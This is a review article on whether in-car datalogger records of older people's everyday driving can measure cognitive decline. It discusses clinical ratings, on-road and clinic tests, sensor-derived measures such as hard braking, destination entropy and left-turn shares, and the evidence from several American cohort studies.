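# Naturalistic driving data as a measure of age-related functional decline: validity, confounds and fairness

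## Driving records and the case for reading decline from them

Naturalistic driving data are records of a person's ordinary driving in their own car, with no set route and no examiner. They usually come from a datalogger, a device in the car that records position, speed, acceleration and sometimes engine data on every trip. Researchers have fitted dataloggers to the cars of several thousand volunteers aged 65 and over, examined the volunteers' cognition regularly, and looked for driving patterns that accompany functional decline, meaning any loss of ability in everyday tasks, whether the cause is cognitive, visual, physical or something else. If such patterns prove reliable, driving data could give early warning of a condition that many people do not know they have.

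*Study protocol for “In-vehicle sensors to detect changes in cognition of older drivers”* (Tappen, Newman and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 11% of Americans aged 65 and over have dementia and another 15 to 20% have the milder impairment that often precedes it. It estimates that 4 to 8 million older people with the milder impairment still drive. Existing services can test only a few of them, which explains the interest in driving records. Wrongly stopping someone from driving also does harm. *Driving Assessment for Persons with Dementia* (Camilleri and Whitehead, 2023) cites a systematic review that links giving up driving with depression, isolation and a higher chance of entering an institution.

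### The abilities that driving uses

To turn left across oncoming traffic in a country that drives on the right, a driver has to see the oncoming cars, judge their speed and distance, keep track of a pedestrian at the far kerb, ignore the billboard, remember that this is the right street, decide when to go, and then steer and accelerate at the same time. Age can weaken nearly all of these abilities. Karthaus and Falkenstein (2016), in *Functional Changes and Driving Performance in Older Drivers*, note that 80 to 90% of traffic information comes in through the eyes. Glasses restore sharpness but not contrast vision or tolerance of glare, so night driving gets riskier. Weaker muscles lengthen braking, and a stiff neck limits how far a driver can look over the shoulder. Many older people also find it harder to filter out irrelevant information and to do two things at once.

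Researchers often sort these demands into the three levels of psychologist John Michon's model: strategic (whether to go, when and by what route), tactical (choosing a gap, changing lanes) and operational (steering and braking from second to second). A datalogger records some evidence of all three, from when trips take place to how hard the driver brakes at a single stop.

Some of these abilities are more closely related to driving than others. Apolinario, Magaldi and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive impairment and driving*, describe a meta-analysis of 27 studies of people with dementia in which visuospatial tests, which measure how well a person judges position and distance, correlated most strongly with driving. Their correlation with on-road performance was still only 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation between drivers. Memory loss, the best-known sign of Alzheimer's disease,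 was a poor guide to driving ability, and some people with severe amnesia drive without great difficulty.

### Clinical terms

Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is measurable cognitive loss beyond normal ageing in a person who still lives independently. About a third of people with MCI develop dementia within five years, according to figures used by Tappen's team. Dementia is cognitive loss severe enough to disrupt everyday life. Its most common cause is Alzheimer's disease, which typically affects memory first. Dementia with Lewy bodies tends to affect attention and alertness first, and one form of frontotemporal dementia tends to start with judgement and social behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect all people with dementia to drive in the same way.

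In preclinical Alzheimer's disease, a person has biological signs of the disease but still scores normally on cognitive tests. Doctors find those signs with a brain scan for the protein amyloid or a test of spinal fluid. *Identifying and Predicting Cognitive Decline Using Multi-Modal Sensor Data* (2025) reports that blood tests are approaching the accuracy of spinal fluid tests.

Almost every driving study uses the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) and the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA). The CDR broadly measures how someone manages in daily life. A clinician interviews the person and someone who knows them well, then rates memory, orientation, judgement, community life, home and hobbies, and personal care. An overall rating of 0 means no impairment, 0.5 very mild, 1 mild, 2 moderate and 3 severe. The MoCA measures performance on the day, using a ten-minute test of memory, attention, language,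 orientation, planning and visuospatial skill, scored out of 30.

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the labels suggest, and this uncertainty carries over to any model trained to predict a diagnosis. Apolinario and colleagues treat a CDR of 0.5 as very mild dementia. Hardt, Basulto-Elias and colleagues (2026), in *Turns and downturns in aging drivers*, expect the same rating in people with MCI, and use a questionnaire about daily activities to help separate them from people with dementia. Tappen, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor-Detected Differences in Behaviors of Older Drivers*, add a "pre-MCI" group for people with either an abnormal CDR or an abnormal test result, but not both. A person's category can also become milder over time. Of the 132 drivers whom Hardt's team had assessed twice, a year apart, 14 had returned to a milder category.

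### Present ways of assessing older drivers

Clinic tests are the cheapest option. Road Safe Seniors' *Assessing functional abilities for driving* recommends a toolbox for American clinicians that covers vision, cognition, and motor and sensory function. Two of the most common tests in the research are the Trail Making Test and the Useful Field of View test. In Part B of the Trail Making Test, the person is timed while joining numbers and letters in alternating order. In the Useful Field of View test, the person responds to one object at the centre of a screen while locating another at its edge.

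A test's sensitivity is the share of impaired people it flags, and its specificity is the share of unimpaired people it clears. Suppose a test scores five drivers for likely impairment. The two impaired drivers score 8 and 5, and the three unimpaired drivers score 6, 3 and 2. If the test flags scores of 5 or more, it catches both impaired drivers and clears two of the three unimpaired drivers, so its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 67%. Raising the cut-off to 7 lowers sensitivity to 50% and raises specificity to 100%.

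The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a choice of cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen impaired driver scores higher than a randomly chosen unimpaired one. The example has six such pairs, and the impaired driver scores higher in all but one, where the impaired driver scores 5 and the unimpaired driver scores 6. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

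Krasniuk, Crizzle and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Tests Predicting On-Road Performance in Older Drivers with Cognitive Impairment*, compared the Trail Making Test and the Useful Field of View test with the road-test results of 100 drivers whom doctors or others had referred for a full driving evaluation. Part B of the Trail Making Test had an AUC of 0.70. The best part of the Useful Field of View test reached 0.76, with 78.9% sensitivity and 73.5% specificity at the chosen cut-off. At that cut-off, it would have missed about one in five of the drivers who failed on the road and flagged about a quarter of those who passed. That is accurate enough to help decide whom to assess further, but far from accurate enough to justify taking away a licence.

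A Swiss study, *Strong evidence for age as the single most dominant predictor*, found that age predicted failure on a medically supervised driving test better than any of the four standard cognitive tests, with the odds of failing rising 9% for each year of age. Any score that tracks age will therefore appear valid.

Most specialists regard the on-road test as the gold standard. *Cultural Translation and Adaptation of the Performance Analysis of Driving Ability (P‐Drive)* (Ziswiler, Patomella and Margot-Cattin, 2026) describes one well-regarded version. The person drives a dual-control car along a planned route that gets progressively harder. An instructor sits in front for safety, and an occupational therapist sits silently in the back, takes notes, and later scores 25 items from 1 (incompetent) to 4 (competent).

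The main strength of an on-road test is that it measures real driving. But nobody controls the weather or the other cars, and Karthaus and Falkenstein doubt that a planned route will reliably produce the situations that older drivers find difficult. Bellagamba, Vionnet and colleagues (2020), in *Standardized on-road tests assessing fitness-to-drive in people with cognitive impairments*, found that the available tests differ widely and that researchers know little about their measurement quality. On-road tests are treated as the gold standard, but their poorly known reliability makes it hard to calibrate other measures against them with confidence.

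In a simulator, researchers can control the test so that every driver meets the same car pulling out of the same driveway, and nobody gets hurt. But simulators make people sick, especially older people. Simulator sickness contributed to substantial gaps in the data from *Medical Marijuana Initiation and Simulated Driving Performance Among Mid-to-Late-Life Adults*, a 2026 feasibility study by Ennis, Hou and colleagues that enrolled 44 adults aged 50 and over. Researchers also disagree about whether simulated driving is a valid substitute for real driving. *Enhancing Driving Ability in Older Adults through Health Exercises and Physical Activity* cites a review of 44 studies, about a third of which rejected the simulator's validity.

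The remaining option is to ask drivers themselves, which costs nothing, but they can misjudge their own driving. Karthaus and Falkenstein cite a study in which 85% of older drivers rated themselves good or excellent, regardless of their record of crashes and citations. Dementia can make this worse by taking away people's insight into their own deficits. Apolinario and colleagues report that 38% of the Alzheimer's patients who failed one road test still considered themselves safe drivers. Even honest reports of simple quantities can be wrong. *Naturalistic Driving* points out that people forget to fill in driving logs or to note who was driving.

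### What a continuous record adds

The first attraction of driving records is the amount of data they provide. A datalogger may capture hundreds of trips per person, whereas a road test covers only one drive. *AIoT-based Continuous, Contextualized, and Explainable Driving Assessment for Older Adults* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that, with this much data, routine driving could reveal gradual change that a clinic visit every year or two would miss.

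Hardt and colleagues make the subtler and probably better argument that only a record of free driving can show whether someone has started to avoid left turns. Road tests and simulators use a set route, so everyone makes the same number of left turns, and drivers rarely mention avoiding them in surveys. Such avoidance is a form of self-regulation, which means changing when, where or how much one drives, for example by giving up night trips.

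Even before any data are collected, there are two reasons to be cautious about reading decline from driving records. First, Karthaus and Falkenstein point out that routine driving relies mostly on automatic skills that hold up well with age, and that only complex or unexpected situations strain attention and planning. Most of what a datalogger records is routine driving. Second, Li, Eby and colleagues (2017) note in *Longitudinal Research on Aging Drivers (LongROAD)* that many changes in driving follow from preference or lifestyle rather than failing ability. Someone who stops driving at night may have poor eyesight, or may no longer want to go out in the evening.

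Four American cohorts supply much of the evidence:

- DRIVES, at Washington University in St. Louis, follows drivers aged 65 and over with dataloggers and yearly cognitive assessment, and supplied the 321 people whom Chen, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Early Detours*, analysed.
- LongROAD enrolled 2,990 drivers aged 65 to 79 at five sites between 2015 and 2017, and left out anyone with significant cognitive impairment at the start.
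- The University of Nebraska study, the source of Hardt's data, enrolled 182 drivers aged 65 to 90 around Omaha and pairs about three months of recorded driving with yearly cognitive assessments.
- The Florida Atlantic University study, run by Tappen's team, planned to enrol 460 drivers, with sensors and two cameras in each car and cognitive tests every three months for three years.

### Four things a score might measure

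Liu's team want to assess driving safety, while Tappen's team want to detect cognitive change. They would use much the same sensors, and the two aims are easy to confuse. A driving score could measure at least four things: brain disease, a clinical diagnosis, everyday function, or crash risk. A score for brain disease would be checked against a scan or a spinal fluid sample, one for diagnosis against clinicians' judgement, one for function against how well the person manages daily tasks (including driving), and one for crash risk against actual crashes.

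Brain disease, diagnosed impairment and loss of function do not always occur together. People with preclinical Alzheimer's disease have the brain disease but no diagnosis of impairment. Someone with cataracts may have lost a good deal of function without any brain disease. A diagnosis also does not establish how well someone functions. Apolinario and colleagues describe an Australian study of 115 memory-clinic patients in which 65% of drivers with a Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) of 0.5 and 42% of those with a CDR of 1 passed a road test.

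Function is even less closely tied to crashes. *The trail making test as a screening instrument for driving performance* cites research on drivers aged 80 or more who failed a road test. Their risk of an injury crash over the next two years was 1.7 times the usual risk, about the same increase as for drivers with 0.08% blood alcohol, yet 98.8% of them had no such crash. Crashes are also hard to count. Camilleri and Whitehead describe a review in which every study that relied on caregivers' reports found more crashes among drivers with dementia, but only one of the three that used state records did.

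Evidence that a driving score is valid for one target does not show that it is valid for another. A score that identifies people with mild cognitive impairment may justify offering them a memory assessment and still be of almost no use to a licensing authority.

### The argument in five premises

The case for using driving records to identify decline needs all of the following to be true.

1. **Decline changes driving.** The change also has to appear in what the sensors record, and early enough to matter.
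2. **Researchers can tell that change apart from changes with other causes.** A new car, a house move, roadworks or a bad hip can all alter the same measurements.
3. **A model can recognise the change in people it has not seen.** Karthaus and Falkenstein mention a set of clinic tests that identified unsafe drivers with 91% sensitivity, but its developers had checked it on the same sample they built it from. Driving models can fall into the same trap, and more deeply, since one person's trips resemble each other so closely.
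4. **The score carries information worth acting on.** Someone has to be able to do something better with it than without it, and that depends on which of the four targets it measures.
5. **Acting on the score treats people fairly.** Errors may fall more heavily on some groups than others, and a driver may never have agreed to the assessment or have any way to contest it.

A high AUC, which tends to be the headline result, is relevant mainly to the third premise. The following sections test the premises in order, starting with what the sensors record.

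## What the sensors record and how it becomes a measure

A datalogger records things like position, speed and acceleration, not caution or confusion. To turn those readings into a measure of someone's driving, researchers have to decide how long a trip must be to count, what level of deceleration counts as hard braking and when night begins. Their definitions differ enough to change the results.

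### From ignition to monthly figure

Most dataloggers plug into the car's diagnostic port, the socket that mechanics use to read fault codes, and run off the car's battery. A satellite receiver supplies position, speed and time. An accelerometer measures braking, acceleration and the sideways force in bends, and a gyroscope measures how fast the car is rotating. The port can also supply data such as engine speed and throttle position, which roughly tracks how hard the driver is pressing the accelerator. Some studies add cameras that face the road and the cabin.

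The cohorts' sensors take readings at very different rates. The DRIVES device logs time, position and speed every 30 seconds (Bayat, Babulal and colleagues, *GPS driving*, 2021). At 50 km/h a car covers more than 400 metres in that time, so the log is good enough to show where someone went but shows almost nothing about how they took a particular corner. The device also sends an alert when its motion readings pass a set threshold. The Florida Atlantic sensors take a reading every one to five seconds. The Nebraska equipment records position five times a second and motion about 100 times a second, and the team reduced these data to one reading a second to analyse turns.

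Researchers then divide the record into trips. *White Matter Hyperintensity Burden and Decline in Driving Performance Among Older Adults* (Parihar, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a trip as the period from ignition on to ignition off, provided the car moved at least 100 metres. Tappen and colleagues instead exclude trips shorter than a minute and implausible readings, such as an average speed of zero. Under either rule, a drive to the shops with a stop for petrol counts as two trips.

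*Using Naturalistic Driving Data to Predict Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia* (Di, Shi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by using the trip chain, a series of trips that starts and ends at home. But the procedure probably missed many returns home. LongROAD drivers averaged about 116 trips a month and only 8 chains, which would mean they got home once every 14 trips, or about every four days. Most people get home more often than that. Minutes per chain was still among the most useful variables in the model.

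Cleaning the data involves similar judgement calls. Parihar's team truncate monthly figures at the 99th percentile, which stops a faulty sensor from dominating an average but also trims the worst real months. They count a jolt above 2.5 g as a crash (1 g is the acceleration of free fall) and discard anything above 20 g as a probable sensor fault. By that definition, the estimated crash rate among drivers who developed cognitive impairment eventually reached 15 to 20 a year. Hardly anyone could keep driving after that many real crashes, so many of the recorded ones must be something else, perhaps potholes, kerbs or a knock to the device.

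Finally, researchers combine the data, usually by month. LongROAD's 2,977 drivers with usable data produced 90,443 monthly records, each with 29 driving variables. The choice of a month may not matter much, because Chen, Brown and colleagues (2025) repeated their analysis by week in *Identifying major depressive disorder in older adults through naturalistic driving behaviors* and found no significant difference.

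It is less clear how long a record has to be. In *Human-Centered Multi-Sensor Framework for Identifying Driving Patterns Associated with Cognitive Decline*, Moshfeghi, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026) tried their Florida Atlantic model on each driver's first 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 trips. The model did best with 50 trips, which they equate with about four months of driving, based on the typical driver's average number of trips per month over the full 28-month study. At LongROAD's rate, 50 trips take less than two weeks.

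### Four families of measures

Nearly all measures derived from the sensor data describe how much a person drives, the area they cover by car (their driving space), when they drive or how they handle the car.

| Family | Examples | Average month in LongROAD |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of driving | Trips, distance, time at the wheel | 116 trips, 762 miles, 27 hours |
| Driving space | Distance from home, spread of destinations | 65% of distance within 15 miles of home |
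| Timing | Night trips, rush-hour trips | 9 night trips, 9 in the weekday morning peak |
| Handling of the car | Speeding, hard braking, cornering | 7 speeding events, 4 hard braking events |

Some variables fit none of these. Moshfeghi and colleagues list 31 "driving behavior indices" from the sensors, including fuel level and outside air temperature. Their final model kept the variability of air temperature, which is a measure of the weather.

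Even a simple measure such as the number of night trips depends on how a study defines night. Di's team count a trip as a night trip if the sun is more than six degrees below the horizon for at least 80% of it. Moshfeghi's team count any trip that starts between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. A 6.30 p.m. drive in December therefore counts as a night trip for Di's team but not for Moshfeghi's, although the driver faces glare and poor contrast either way.

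### Measuring driving space

The radius of gyration measures how widely a driver's destinations spread around their centre. Bayat and colleagues define it as

$$r_g = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i\,(r_i - r_{cm})^2}$$

where $r_i$ is the position of destination $i$, $n_i$ is the number of visits to it, $N$ is the total number of visits, and $r_{cm}$ is the average position of all visits.

Suppose a woman makes 20 visits in a month along one straight road: 10 to a supermarket 2 km from home, 5 to her daughter's house at 4 km and 5 to a clinic at 12 km. The average position is 5 km from home, and the radius of gyration is 4.1 km. If she also makes one visit to a friend 400 km away, the radius rises to 84 km. Among Bayat's drivers without preclinical Alzheimer's disease, the average radius was 67 km and the standard deviation, a measure of the spread between drivers, was 99 km. A few long journeys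 probably account for much of that spread. *On the regularity of human mobility patterns at times of a pandemic* (2021) points out that someone can also cover a great distance and keep a small radius by staying within a confined area.

Destination entropy measures how evenly a driver spreads visits over places. *The Scales of Human Mobility* (2021) gives the standard formula,

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

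where $p_i$ is the share of visits that go to destination $i$. Random entropy ignores the shares and uses only the number of different destinations, $M$:

$$S_{rand} = \log_2 M$$

The woman in the example makes half her visits to the supermarket and a quarter to each of the other two places. Her destination entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits, and her random entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58. If she instead makes 16 visits to the supermarket and 2 to each of the others, her destination entropy falls to 0.92. Her random entropy stays at 1.58, because she still goes to three places.

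*Urban Mobility* (2022) notes that random entropy and destination entropy are equal only when a person visits every place equally often. They can also move in opposite directions. In the phone-location data used in *On the regularity of human mobility patterns at times of a pandemic*, random entropy rose after early March 2020 while destination entropy fell, possibly because people stopped at more places but divided their time among them less evenly.

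Random entropy is the logarithm of the number of distinct destinations, so it adds little to a model that already includes that number. Some studies still use it as a separate outcome, including the one reported in HealthDay's *Declines in driving frequency complexity seen for drivers with mild cognitive impairment*.

The names and descriptions researchers give these measures are not always reliable. *Major Depressive Disorder and Driving Behavior Among Older Adults* (Babulal, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes radius of gyration as the speed of turning and steering, which is unrelated to its formula. Parihar and colleagues describe entropy as variability of route, but if they calculate it from destinations, taking a new road to the same clinic does not change a driver's entropy. *Estimating the resilience to natural disasters by using call detail records* (2019) describes a third version,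 "true" entropy, which accounts for the order of visits but not the roads between them.

### Measuring how the car is handled

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes:

$$j = \frac{da}{dt}$$

High jerk means abrupt driving. A driver who takes a full second to reach a deceleration of 3 m/s² produces a jerk of 3 m/s³, while one who stamps on the brake and reaches it in a quarter of a second produces 12 m/s³.

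Average jerk was the most useful driving measure in Bayat's model of preclinical Alzheimer's disease, but it is unclear what it measured. The paper does not explain how the team calculated it, and speeds logged 30 seconds apart cannot capture sudden braking. The average acceleration in the same table is about 2.8 m/s², or nearly 0.3 g, which is close to what the Florida team count as a hard event. Nobody averages that over a whole trip, so both averages probably cover only selected moments.

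A hard braking event is a deceleration above a set threshold. At 0.35 g, the condition is

$$a \le -0.35 \times 9.81 \text{ m/s}^2 \approx -3.4 \text{ m/s}^2$$

A car braking at that rate slows by about 12 km/h every second and takes four seconds and 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h. This is firm braking, but well short of an emergency stop.

Small changes to the threshold greatly change the number of hard braking events counted. LongROAD drivers averaged 3.8 events a month at 0.35 g, 0.9 at 0.40 g and 0.005 at 0.75 g, so raising the threshold from 0.35 g to 0.40 g removed three-quarters of the events. Counts differ even more between studies. Unimpaired drivers in the Florida study, which uses 0.3 g, averaged 1.22 events per trip. The LongROAD figure works out at about 0.03 per trip, and Babulal and colleagues estimate about 0.0006 for DRIVES drivers without depression. The thresholds are too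 similar to explain this roughly 2,000-fold range, so the devices or the counting procedures must also differ. Hard braking counts may still be comparable within one study, but the raw counts are of little use for comparing studies.

### What people choose to drive and how well they drive it

Self-regulation is how much, where and when a person chooses to drive, and control is how well they handle the car. Measures of amount, space and timing mostly record self-regulation, while measures of braking and cornering mostly record control. The division is rough because a driver who chooses empty roads has less need to brake. According to Tappen and colleagues, it is also unclear whether self-regulation is a deliberate response to reduced ability.

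Self-regulation and control can change the same measure in opposite directions. The number of hard braking events in a month equals the miles driven times the hazards per mile times the chance of braking hard at each hazard. Suppose a man drives 700 miles a month, meets 0.2 hazards per mile and brakes hard at 2.5% of them, which gives 3.5 events. His attention then declines and the chance doubles to 5%, but he also cuts back to 400 miles a month on quieter roads with 0.15 hazards per mile. He now has 3 events a month, fewer than before, even though his control has got much worse.

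Dividing by distance helps in this case, because his rate rises from 0.005 to 0.0075 events per mile. But if his new roads are quiet enough to halve the hazards to 0.1 per mile, the rate stays at 0.005 and the data again fail to show his decline. To detect it, researchers would need to count the hazards, which a datalogger without a camera cannot do.

The chance of braking hard is also difficult to interpret. A driver may brake hard because they noticed a hazard late, or because they reacted promptly to something sudden. A driver who never notices the hazard may not brake at all. Moshfeghi and colleagues found less hard braking among drivers with MCI and attributed this to poor hazard perception. Parihar and colleagues found that hard braking increased over time in some drivers who became impaired, and they class it as a driving error. Either explanation could be right, but accepting both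 allows almost any result to count as a sign of decline. A study of hard braking is therefore much more convincing if the researchers state beforehand whether they expect decline to increase or reduce it.

### A full example: left turns in Nebraska

Hardt and colleagues tested whether drivers with cognitive decline make fewer left turns. The number of left turns is a measure of drivers' choices, and even a count this simple takes a lot of work to produce.

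The team recorded each car for 12 weeks and took its heading, the compass direction in degrees, from the gyroscope and magnetometer, because satellite data are less reliable at the low speeds of a junction. They first removed the jump between 359 and 0 that occurs whenever a car passes through north. They then estimated the rate of turning at each second from the headings one second before and one second after:

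$$h'(t) \approx \frac{h(t+1) - h(t-1)}{2}$$

This let the researchers identify each stretch in which the car kept turning the same way. They counted a right turn if the heading rose by more than 70 degrees over the stretch, and a left turn if it fell by more than 70 degrees. For example, a change in heading from 10 to 95 degrees counted as a right turn, but a 40-degree bend in the road did not count as a turn.

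A square junction requires a 90-degree turn, but real turns often fall short of that, so the threshold is set at 70 degrees. The team tried every value from 30 to 100 degrees in steps of five and found stable results between 50 and 80, which makes 70 a reasonable choice. The method's weakness is that it also counts some bends and roundabouts, and treats a left turn at a green arrow or out of a parking space the same as one across a busy road.

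Of the 182 drivers enrolled, 106 remained in the analysis. Most of the others had not yet had their second cognitive assessment, and the team also excluded the 14 whose category had become milder. The 106 drivers made 216,531 turns, of which 109,904 (50.8%) were to the left. A share near half is expected, because when someone drives out and back by the same road, each left turn on the way out becomes a right turn on the way back. In LongROAD the share was about 52%.

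Hardt's team put the drivers into four classes by increasing severity: normal at both assessments, newly impaired, MCI at both, and MCI that had progressed to Alzheimer's disease. Their model was

$$\log\frac{P(\text{left})}{1-P(\text{left})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_i + \gamma_i$$

where $X_i$ is the driver's class, from 1 to 4, and $\gamma_i$ is a random intercept, an allowance for that driver's own tendency to turn left. The estimate of $\beta_1$ was −0.02. Each step up in severity thus multiplies the odds of a left turn by 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.964 to 0.996.

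Overall, 50.8% of turns were left turns, which gives odds of 0.508/0.492, or 1.033. Each step multiplies the odds by 0.98, so three steps reduce them to 0.972, or 49.3% left turns, a fall of 1.5 percentage points. An average driver in the study made 1,037 left turns in the 12 weeks. Replacing about 15 of them, little more than one a week, with three right turns each round the block could produce a fall of that size.

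This effect is very weak evidence about any one person. The share of left turns had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across drivers, which is larger than the whole effect. If the mildest and most severe classes each had that standard deviation and their averages were 1.5 points apart, a random driver from the most severe class would have a lower share than a random driver from the mildest about 68% of the time, an AUC of 0.68.

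The unmodelled averages give less support to the idea of an early warning. They were 51.0% for drivers who stayed normal, 51.2% for the newly impaired, 50.5% for those with MCI throughout and 48.8% for those who progressed to Alzheimer's disease. Most of the fall is in the last group, which had 11 people. The newly impaired, who are the most important group for an early warning to identify, turned left slightly more often than the drivers who stayed normal.

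Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the trend was similar across participants but that there were too few of them for the differences to be significant. The huge number of turns gives a more precise estimate of each driver's share, but cognitive class varies only between drivers, so the evidence on cognition comes from only 106 people. The team cites a suggestion that comparisons involving preclinical Alzheimer's disease need about 150 people per group.

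They also left age and sex out of the model, mistakenly assuming that the random intercepts captured them. Women made up 77% of the drivers who stayed normal and 36% of those who progressed to Alzheimer's disease. If women turned left slightly more often than men, that difference would show up as an effect of cognitive class, even if cognition had no effect on turning. The random intercepts cannot prevent this because the model assumes that they average zero in every class, so they absorb only the variation that class leaves unexplained.

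Age could distort the results in the same way, since the drivers who stayed cognitively normal averaged 74 years and those with MCI throughout averaged 77. Adding terms for age and sex alongside the random intercepts, as Parihar and colleagues do, would address this. Hardt's team say their design rules out such terms, but cognitive class, like age and sex, has a single value per driver, and the model can accommodate it.

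The effect may still be real. An earlier LongROAD analysis, which Hardt's team cite, also ranked the ratio of right to left turns among its most predictive measures. But the Nebraska team recorded only one period of driving per person, so they compared different people and could not see whether anyone turned left less often over time.

One proposal is to follow drivers for longer and compare each with their own baseline. This would control for sex and every other fixed trait, but not for chance. If turns behaved like coin tosses, which is only roughly true, an average driver's share would typically differ by about 1.6 percentage points between two 12-week records even if their cognition had not changed.

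## How driving changes with cognitive impairment

Any effect of cognitive decline on driving should be largest in people who already have dementia, as it was for left turns in Nebraska. But an early warning has to work in people with MCI or preclinical disease, whose driving may barely differ from anyone else's.

### Mild Alzheimer's disease on video

*Detection of Risky Driving Behaviors in the Naturalistic Environment* (Davis, Wang and colleagues, 2018) compared 44 people with mild Alzheimer's disease to 16 healthy people of similar age. Cameras in each person's own car recorded two weeks of ordinary driving, about 420 hours in total. A program picked out the moments when errors are most likely, such as turns, junctions, rapid stops and lane changes. Five staff members then watched those moments and classified each mistake by type and severity.

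After adjustment for mileage, the drivers with Alzheimer's disease had error scores about three times as high as the healthy drivers (0.74 against 0.23). They drifted within their lanes and did not look far enough ahead. The healthy drivers more often used their phones, pulled out too quickly and left themselves no way out in tight traffic. The researchers suggest that people with Alzheimer's disease may avoid distractions to stay safe. If so, the disease increases some errors and reduces others, and a total error count combines these opposite effects.

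The team also trained a model on eight types of error, which correctly classified 43 of the 44 patients and 12 of the 16 healthy drivers. Healthy drivers did worse on six of the eight types, so the model partly relied on worse driving to identify healthy people. Its accuracy is probably overestimated, because the team chose the eight types from 54 measures based on their correlation with diagnosis in these same 60 people. A simple total score, adjusted for mileage, correctly classified 92.7% of the patients but only a third of the healthy drivers.

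Everyone in the study had first passed a road test, which removed the worst drivers and probably made the effect of the disease look smaller than it is. A bigger problem for driving records is that an ordinary datalogger would miss most of what the staff saw, because position and speed data don't clearly show a slight drift within the lane or a phone in the hand. It would pick up the difference in daily distance, which was reportedly about 16 miles for the people with Alzheimer's disease and about 26 for the healthy drivers.

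### Preclinical disease

The Washington University team behind DRIVES looked for changes much earlier, in people whose cognition still tested as normal. They had some reason to expect changes because people with preclinical Alzheimer's disease do worse on road tests. In 2019, Roe, Stout and colleagues reported on 20 drivers they had followed for two and a half years, 10 of whom had amyloid on a brain scan. The drivers with amyloid took fewer trips, drove on fewer days and went to fewer places, and their number of driving days fell faster. They also had fewer trips with any speeding, hard braking or sudden acceleration, which the study counted as aggressive driving. But they reported more trouble driving because of their eyesight, which could explain some of why they drove less.

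With 10 people in each group, an ordinary comparison reaches significance only if the groups differ by at least about 0.9 standard deviations. Differences that large in a small sample tend to shrink in a bigger one. Bayat and colleagues used records from 2019 to compare 64 drivers with preclinical disease to 75 without it. The differences were in the same direction as before, but all were small.

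| Average per month | Preclinical disease | No preclinical disease | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 103 | 114 | 0.25 |
| Distance | 788 km | 892 km | 0.28 |
| Night trips | 46 | 53 | 0.35 |
| Different destinations | 35 | 38 | 0.25 |
| Hard braking events per mile | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.15 |
| Average jerk | 1.39 m/s³ | 1.46 m/s³ | 0.39 |

The largest of these gaps, in jerk, would give an AUC of only about 0.61 on its own. Age could also explain much of the pattern, because the driving averages are not adjusted for it. The drivers with preclinical disease averaged 79.1 years and the others 75.7, a gap of 0.7 standard deviations, which is larger than the gap in any driving measure. Older people tend to drive less whether or not they have amyloid in the brain.

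Bayat's models nonetheless reached high AUCs of 0.82 from driving alone and 0.96 from driving, age and APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. These figures are almost certainly inflated. A model with only age and the gene variant scored 0.88, but an age gap of 0.7 standard deviations would give an AUC of only about 0.69 if ages are roughly normally distributed. The variant can add very little, because 33% of one group and 30% of the other carried it.

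The likely cause is that the team treated each month of a driver's record as an independent case, so months from the same driver could appear in both the training and test data. The model could then recognise drivers by their age and genotype, or by their driving habits. An earlier DRIVES analysis with a simpler model had more modest results. *Naturalistic Driving Behavior as a Neurobehavioral Marker of Preclinical Alzheimer’s Disease* (Babulal, 2019) compared 36 people with preclinical disease and 134 without it. Five driving variables gave an AUC of 0.73, which rose to 0.80 with age, sex, race and education and to 0.84 with APOE ε4.

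The most striking difference in drivers with preclinical Alzheimer's disease is in speeding. *Evaluation of Naturalistic Driving Behavior Using In-Vehicle Monitoring Technology* (Davis, Babulal and colleagues, 2020) compared three months of driving by 33 people: 11 with early Alzheimer's disease, 11 with preclinical disease and 11 with neither.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Neither | Preclinical disease | Early Alzheimer's disease |
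|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | 58.5 | 10.1 | 39.6 |
| Hard braking | 19.7 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Hard acceleration | 12.3 | 7.6 | 20.0 |

Drivers without amyloid had nearly six times the speeding rate of drivers with preclinical disease, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 18.9 times. With 11 people in a group, one or two habitual speeders can change its rate substantially. The differences in hard braking and hard acceleration could easily be due to chance.

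The drivers with early Alzheimer's disease drove more like the healthy drivers than like those with preclinical disease. The team proposes that people compensate at first by driving more slowly, then lose the self-control or insight that kept them cautious. If so, a score that treats less speeding as a sign of decline would show a driver improving as the disease progressed. But the study did not follow anyone from one stage to the next. The people with early Alzheimer's disease also lived in Rhode Island, while the other 22 lived in St. Louis, so different roads or weather could explain the apparent return to normal.

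The Rhode Island cars also had cameras, so the datalogger's counts could be compared with video. Recorded speeding correlated strongly (0.81) with collisions and near misses on video, but hard braking and hard acceleration had no consistent relationship with visible errors. The sample was only 11 drivers, but the result weakens the case for hard braking, one of the most widely used measures in the field.

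Later DRIVES work partly conflicts with the idea of cautious early driving. *Adverse driving behaviors increase over time* (2022), a study of 137 older adults, links abnormal amyloid with a rise in adverse driving. Both findings could be true, since a driver can start with few hard stops and have more each year. An average number of hard stops could then come from a healthy driver or from one who is partway between early caution and later adverse driving.

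It is also unclear whether cognition connects amyloid with driving. *Driving Is Better Than Most Brain Tests*, an article in Washington University's *The Common Reader*, describes a DRIVES analysis in which people whose attention was declining drove less, went out less at night and visited fewer new places. Among people with preclinical disease, though, attention explained only about 1% of the worsening in driving scores, and no cognitive change predicted the increases in hard braking, sudden acceleration or speeding. Either the cognitive tests are not sensitive enough to detect the relevant change, or something else causes the riskier driving.

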